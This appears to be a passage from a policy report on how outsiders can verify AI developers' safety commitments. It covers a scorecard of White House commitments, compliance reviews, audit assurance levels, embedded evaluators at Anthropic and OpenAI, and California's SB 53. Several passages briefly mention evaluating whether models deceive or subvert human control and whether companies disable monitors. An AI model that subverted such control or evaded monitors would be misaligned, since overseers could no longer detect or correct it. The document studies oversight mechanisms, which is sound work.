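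AI developers do some hidden safety work for their own reasons, such as protecting valuable model weights, so promises to publish could divert effort from that work. But for many of these promises, the effect is probably small. Adding a risk tier to a system card takes so little time that it can hardly weaken a company's security. Outsiders can't measure the diversion directly, because developers don't publish how their safety staff divide their time.

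Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so that rewarding the first person doesn't tempt the second to neglect their work. A developer could similarly separate its report writers from its security staff and testers. But the teams would still compete for money and computing power, and the developer's visible record would become less informative about its hidden conduct. Separately, pressure on visible promises might change which promises companies choose to make.

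### What sixteen companies published

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main scorecard of voluntary commitments. It divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 15 companies that signed in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company received a mark only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Missing evidence counted as zero, which is much how Grossman's buyers would treat silence. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

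Companies scored worst on weight security, averaging 17% according to the abstract and 22.9% according to the results section. The gap matches three marks that Palantir received by default because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier model developer. The abstract's figure is the better guide, since those marks weren't based on evidence about security.

Nineteen of the indicators fit reasonably well into the classes of checkable, noisy and hidden breaches. The table leaves out Palantir's default marks for weight security. Its last column covers the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

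| Class and subject | Indicators | All 16 companies | Six forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable: public reporting, bug bounties, joining a forum for sharing information | 10 | 62% | 82% |
| Noisy: red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| Hidden: weight security, private sharing of information about risks | 6 | 27% | 61% |

Seven of the other indicators, such as whether a company "protects children", are too vague to classify. The remaining four concern watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated images and sound. Companies averaged 92.2% on these four, the highest average for any commitment, but those that didn't make models that generate images or sound, including Anthropic, automatically received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

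Scores fall as breaches become harder to see. Companies may be keeping mainly the promises that outsiders can check, but the method would produce much the same pattern if they kept all their promises equally well, because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero. As Wang and colleagues point out, the companies promised to make information public only in the commitment on reporting. A low score for reporting is therefore evidence of a broken promise, at least for a company whose models the promise covered, while a low score for weight security is mainly evidence that the company has published little about its security.

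The commitment on sharing information shows the same problem within a single promise. All 16 companies received the mark for joining a forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven received the mark for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, received the mark for sharing information with the government. Those two had announced agreements that gave the institute access to their models. A company that had briefed officials privately without announcing it would have scored zero for sharing information with the government.

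The indicators for public reporting all concern published documents, so outsiders can check each of them equally easily. Differences between these indicators therefore can't be due to how visible the conduct is.

| What the company reported | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
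| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. This fits the Transparency Index's commercial explanation. It also shows that being able to check a promise isn't enough to make companies keep it.

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, are an even clearer counterexample. A company has to advertise a bounty for outsiders to respond to it, yet the average score for this commitment was only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Grossman's premises hold unusually well here, because anyone can check a published bounty, announcing it costs almost nothing, and a company obviously knows whether it has one. A missing announcement is therefore good evidence that there was no bounty. Salesforce did run a bounty programme but got no credit because it didn't state that the programme covered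 its AI systems. Companies could leave this promise visibly unfulfilled, presumably because they expected no punishment.

The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 marks before discussing the rest. They attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. The evidence is nearly two years old, and several of these companies have since published much more about their testing and security.

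The scorecard can't properly test whether a good visible record goes with good hidden conduct, because its scores for public reporting and weight security both measure how much a company publishes. Five of the nine companies that scored above 70% for public reporting earned marks for weight security, and none of the other seven did, apart from Palantir's default marks. But a company that publishes little would do badly on both scores however well it guarded its weights. A proper test would need evidence about security that doesn't come from the companies' own publications.

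## How a hidden promise can be made checkable

Someone with access to the companies could have supplied the security evidence that the White House scorecard lacked. The class of a breach depends on how the developer worded its promise and on who can see the evidence. Developers, reviewers and legislators can change both.

| Device | Promise it could help with | Class of breach, before and after | What stays unseen |
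|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Consult outside experts | Hidden, then checkable | What the company showed the experts |
| Compliance review | Restrict access to the weights | Hidden, then noisy | Records the reviewer didn't get |
| Audit | Report all safety tests | Hidden, then noisy | Deliberate deception, at the levels now feasible |
| Embedded assessor | Monitor models used inside the company | Hidden, then noisy | Evidence the company redacts |
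| Disclosure law | Assess the risks of internal use | Hidden, then noisy for the state alone | What the state keeps confidential |

### Rewriting a vague promise

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before deciding how capable a model is and whether its safeguards suffice. Anthropic cannot breach this clause, because "may" also allows it not to seek any input. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which specify the condition that obliges the company to act.

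An if-then promise is still hard to check if only the developer can see the condition. A calendar date solves that problem. A stricter version of Anthropic's sentence might read:

> On the first working day of each quarter, we will publish a document called "Capability Decisions". It will list every model we assessed in the previous quarter, including unreleased models, under code names if necessary. For each model, it will name two outside experts who reviewed the assessment before we decided, and include a signed statement from each.

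Anyone could see that the document was late or that an entry named only one expert. The developer could still hide a breach by leaving a model off the list or showing the experts only reassuring results. But it would then have published a false statement that one employee with the true list could disprove, whereas the old wording would have given that employee nothing to disprove.

OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge needed a similar change. If OpenAI had published how much compute it had secured and promised to report each July what share had gone to the pledged work, a missing report would have been a checkable breach, although outsiders still couldn't have checked whether the figures were true.

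Precise wording has drawbacks. Waiting for two experts could delay an urgent decision, and a developer under pressure to be precise may promise less. Some promises also shouldn't specify the exact action in advance. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially", which is reasonable when attackers keep improving. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company could instead name the sources it will consult about new threats, explain how it will choose among measures, and make someone responsible for them. A reviewer inside the company could check whether it did these things, but the public couldn't.

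### Compliance reviews

In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of such reviews and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI well but have little of that experience. Consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms each have other weaknesses, so the researchers favour combining different kinds of reviewer for all but the simplest reviews.

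They set out three packages, which a company can mix. The last row of the table adds what each would tell the public.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| What they see | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also working messages, system logs and test results |
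| What the company publishes | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What the public learns about a breach | Almost nothing | That the company failed somewhere | Roughly which promise it broke, if the summary includes it |

A developer might promise that only staff who need the model weights can access them. Board minutes can show that the company has such a rule. Approval emails can show whether managers apply it, and interviews may reveal that engineers share an account to save time. The reviewer needs the system logs to find out who opened the files.

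Publishing the result matters just as much, because an announcement that a review took place looks the same whether the company passed or failed. If the company publishes only that, a breach stays hidden from customers however thorough the reviewer was, although the board and some employees may learn of it. Homewood and colleagues note that the company could share fuller results privately with governments and large customers, who could then respond.

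Reviewers also have to decide what counts as compliance. Homewood and colleagues describe turning each promise into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, a company that promises to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release might appoint two people to monitor it and review its threat model every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls. Like rewording, controls give a vague public promise a precise meaning, but that meaning is private.

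### Following a policy and having a good one

A compliance review checks whether a company did what its policy requires, while an adequacy review checks whether the policy, as implemented, is enough to manage the risk. A developer that promised to monitor its internal agents, but used a monitor that missed nine in ten problems, could pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy one.

A developer can publish a required report without adequately supporting its conclusions. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, as its policy requires, and argued in it that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR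 still agreed with the conclusion because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it.

Only a compliance review looks specifically for breaches. But if reviewers never assessed whether the promises were adequate, a company could earn a perfect record by making promises that are easy to keep.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses "audit" to mean both verifying a company's claims and judging its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

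| Level | How the auditor works | What an outsider could conclude from a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, mainly about particular systems | The system passed, if the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, looks at risks across the company | The company's practices probably match its claims, unless it concealed or falsified evidence |
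| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Serious deception is unlikely but possible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception | The company didn't mislead the auditor about anything important |

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

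Suppose a developer ran ten safety tests and published only the seven it passed. An AAL-1 auditor working from the company's own list might see only those seven. An AAL-2 auditor with access to the test records should find the other three, unless someone has deleted them. Audits at the feasible levels should therefore catch carelessness and casual omission more reliably than determined fraud.

A clean audit also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

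### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it does this work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

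Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and employee-like access | Selected models, records and researchers, according to each assessment |
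| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's November reports | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information |
| Disclosing redactions | METR can say that they happened and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo and Transluce will publish reports, with limits on their content; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

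Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that the company can require redactions. METR's first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

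Redactions on that scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Even a heavily redacted assessment can reveal something about a hidden trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but in the private version its central estimate was just below 2, and it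 called a factor above 2 plausible. This does not prove a breach, but without METR, outsiders would not have known that the company was so close to the threshold.

Readers also learn from a redaction notice that evidence exists and that the company chose to withhold it, which they couldn't learn from ordinary silence. They can't assume the evidence is bad, because Anthropic's reason for withholding it would also apply to good news. One remedy is to let someone else read the full text. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company declined, citing commercial sensitivity. On 4 December Byrne asked again, this time for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

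OpenAI's terms are narrower. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks studying how well the company's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may therefore learn about a breach involving an unreleased model without customers finding out.

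Apollo's pilot covers internal use more extensively. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert human control during internal deployment. Under the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

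Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off its monitors during a training run. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If it can't, and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The refusal is a noisy signal of a breach, because a company might also refuse to confirm a mistaken claim.

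The engineer may never speak to Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Homewood and colleagues say one benefit of outside reviews is that employees may tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior management. OpenAI's rule makes that less likely, though the company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

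Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable, and Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Neither Mowshowitz nor NPR mentions a deadline in Altman's promise, and without one outsiders can check that the present terms fall short but can't establish that OpenAI has broken the promise.

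### What an assessor's report is worth

Customers who rely on an assessor observe the assessor's report rather than the developer's conduct, and that report is only as informative as the assessor is able and willing to make it.

Suppose an assessor has a 50% chance per year of finding a breach if there is one, and a 2% chance of wrongly finding one if there isn't. Suppose also that outsiders initially put the chance of a breach at 20%. The table uses the enforcement model with a discount factor of 0.9 and permanent loss of trust after a bad report. All the figures are invented.

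| Share of its adverse findings that the assessor publishes | q | p | Largest gain deterred | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 2% | 3.66 | 11% |
| Half | 25% | 1% | 1.98 | 16% |
| One in ten | 5% | 0.2% | 0.42 | 19% |

An assessor that publishes everything could deter the hospital example's breach, which brought a gain of 3, but one that suppresses half its findings could not. The last column shows how a clean report can falsely reassure customers. If they mistake the least candid assessor for a fully candid one, they will think the report has lowered the risk of a breach to 11%, when the risk has barely changed.

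An assessor has several reasons to be lenient with a developer. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its revenue. They also expect auditors' concern for their reputation to counter this pressure. Transluce is accepting no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for a body that audits the auditors.

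An evaluator's ties to AI companies can be social as well as financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

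Anthropic can indeed expel METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But the public would probably notice, and the expulsion would itself be a bad sign. METR has also shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public, as it did in May. Whether it would do so when the stakes are higher is untested. In its May and November reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR agreed that the risk was low, so neither review gave the company a strong reason to resist.

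### Leaks, costs and frightened employees

Every reviewer who can read a company's security procedures could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure isn't specific to reviewers, but it shows the risk is real. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping documents in a supervised room, logging every file a reviewer opens, and giving each reviewer access to only part of the material. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security. Reviewers may also find weaknesses before thieves do.

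Publishing security practices could help attackers even if no reviewer leaks anything. A company can avoid this by publishing a reviewer's verdict and keeping its methods private. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A thief could learn very little from such a certificate, but so could a customer who wanted to know whether the company had kept a particular promise. A reviewer could certify something more specific, such as that nobody outside an approved list had opened the weights that year, without revealing who was on the list or how the company enforced it. A breach of the weight-security promise would then produce a noisy signal instead of none.

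Developers pay for the time of their own managers, lawyers and engineers as well as the reviewer's fees. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one, so requiring every developer to commission a comprehensive review would favour the largest. Cost is a weak objection for companies that spend billions on computing. The shortage of qualified reviewers is probably the tighter limit; METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

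Self-censorship may be the hardest problem to fix. Employees who fear retaliation, or whose shares would lose value if a release were delayed, may keep quiet or move sensitive conversations to channels that reviewers can't read. The company's lawyers also worry that a review documenting a known danger could help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. A law firm could carry out the review under legal privilege, which would ease that worry but might also keep the findings from the public.

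### California's SB 53

All these arrangements need the developer's consent, but California's SB 53 applies without it. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The version Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 places four main duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

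| Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public sees the framework, but not whether the company follows it |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state, or another authority in an emergency |
| Send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months | The state |

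The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The duty on internal use comes closest to the promises that outsiders can't see. If a developer sends no summary, California's Office of Emergency Services can ask why, but it can't tell from a summary alone whether the company assessed the risk honestly. The public can check even less, because the law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests.

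From 2027 the office must publish an annual report that anonymises and combines information about incidents. Readers may learn that several serious incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible. They could then distrust the whole industry, including careful developers, which is the problem Radner and colleagues' two partners faced.

The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Under the 2025 text, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered someone had secretly copied its weights would not have to report it under that heading if no one had been hurt.

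A fine deters a breach if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain. Unlike lost trust, a fine doesn't depend on customers noticing the breach and agreeing to leave, or on the developer caring about income five years away. It can also deter a breach in a known final round, provided the company still exists to pay it. Courts can demand internal records, so they can fine a developer for conduct that no customer could see.

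SB 53's fines are weak because they are small. If the state penalised one breach in ten, the maximum fine of $1 million would deter only breaches worth less than $100,000 to the company. The law may therefore influence large developers mainly through what they must disclose. A framework or model report gives customers and journalists something to check, and a lawsuit makes a disputed breach common knowledge. The confidential summaries can reduce only the state's trust in a developer, because the public doesn't see them.

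How much the law makes checkable depends on choices California is still making. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. The report lists open questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that California build its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's answers may spread.

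Earlier drafts of the law would have let the Attorney General update its key definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* notes that the final version leaves this to the legislature, on the advice of the state's Department of Technology.

The level of detail in the frameworks may matter most, because SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own rules. If a developer promises to publish a risk tier for each model by a certain date and forgets, the Attorney General has a simple case. A developer that promises to assess risks "where appropriate", as OpenAI did in the framework behind the alleged violation, can argue that an assessment wasn't appropriate. Unless California insists on detail, the law gives developers a reason to make their promises too vague for anyone to prove a breach.
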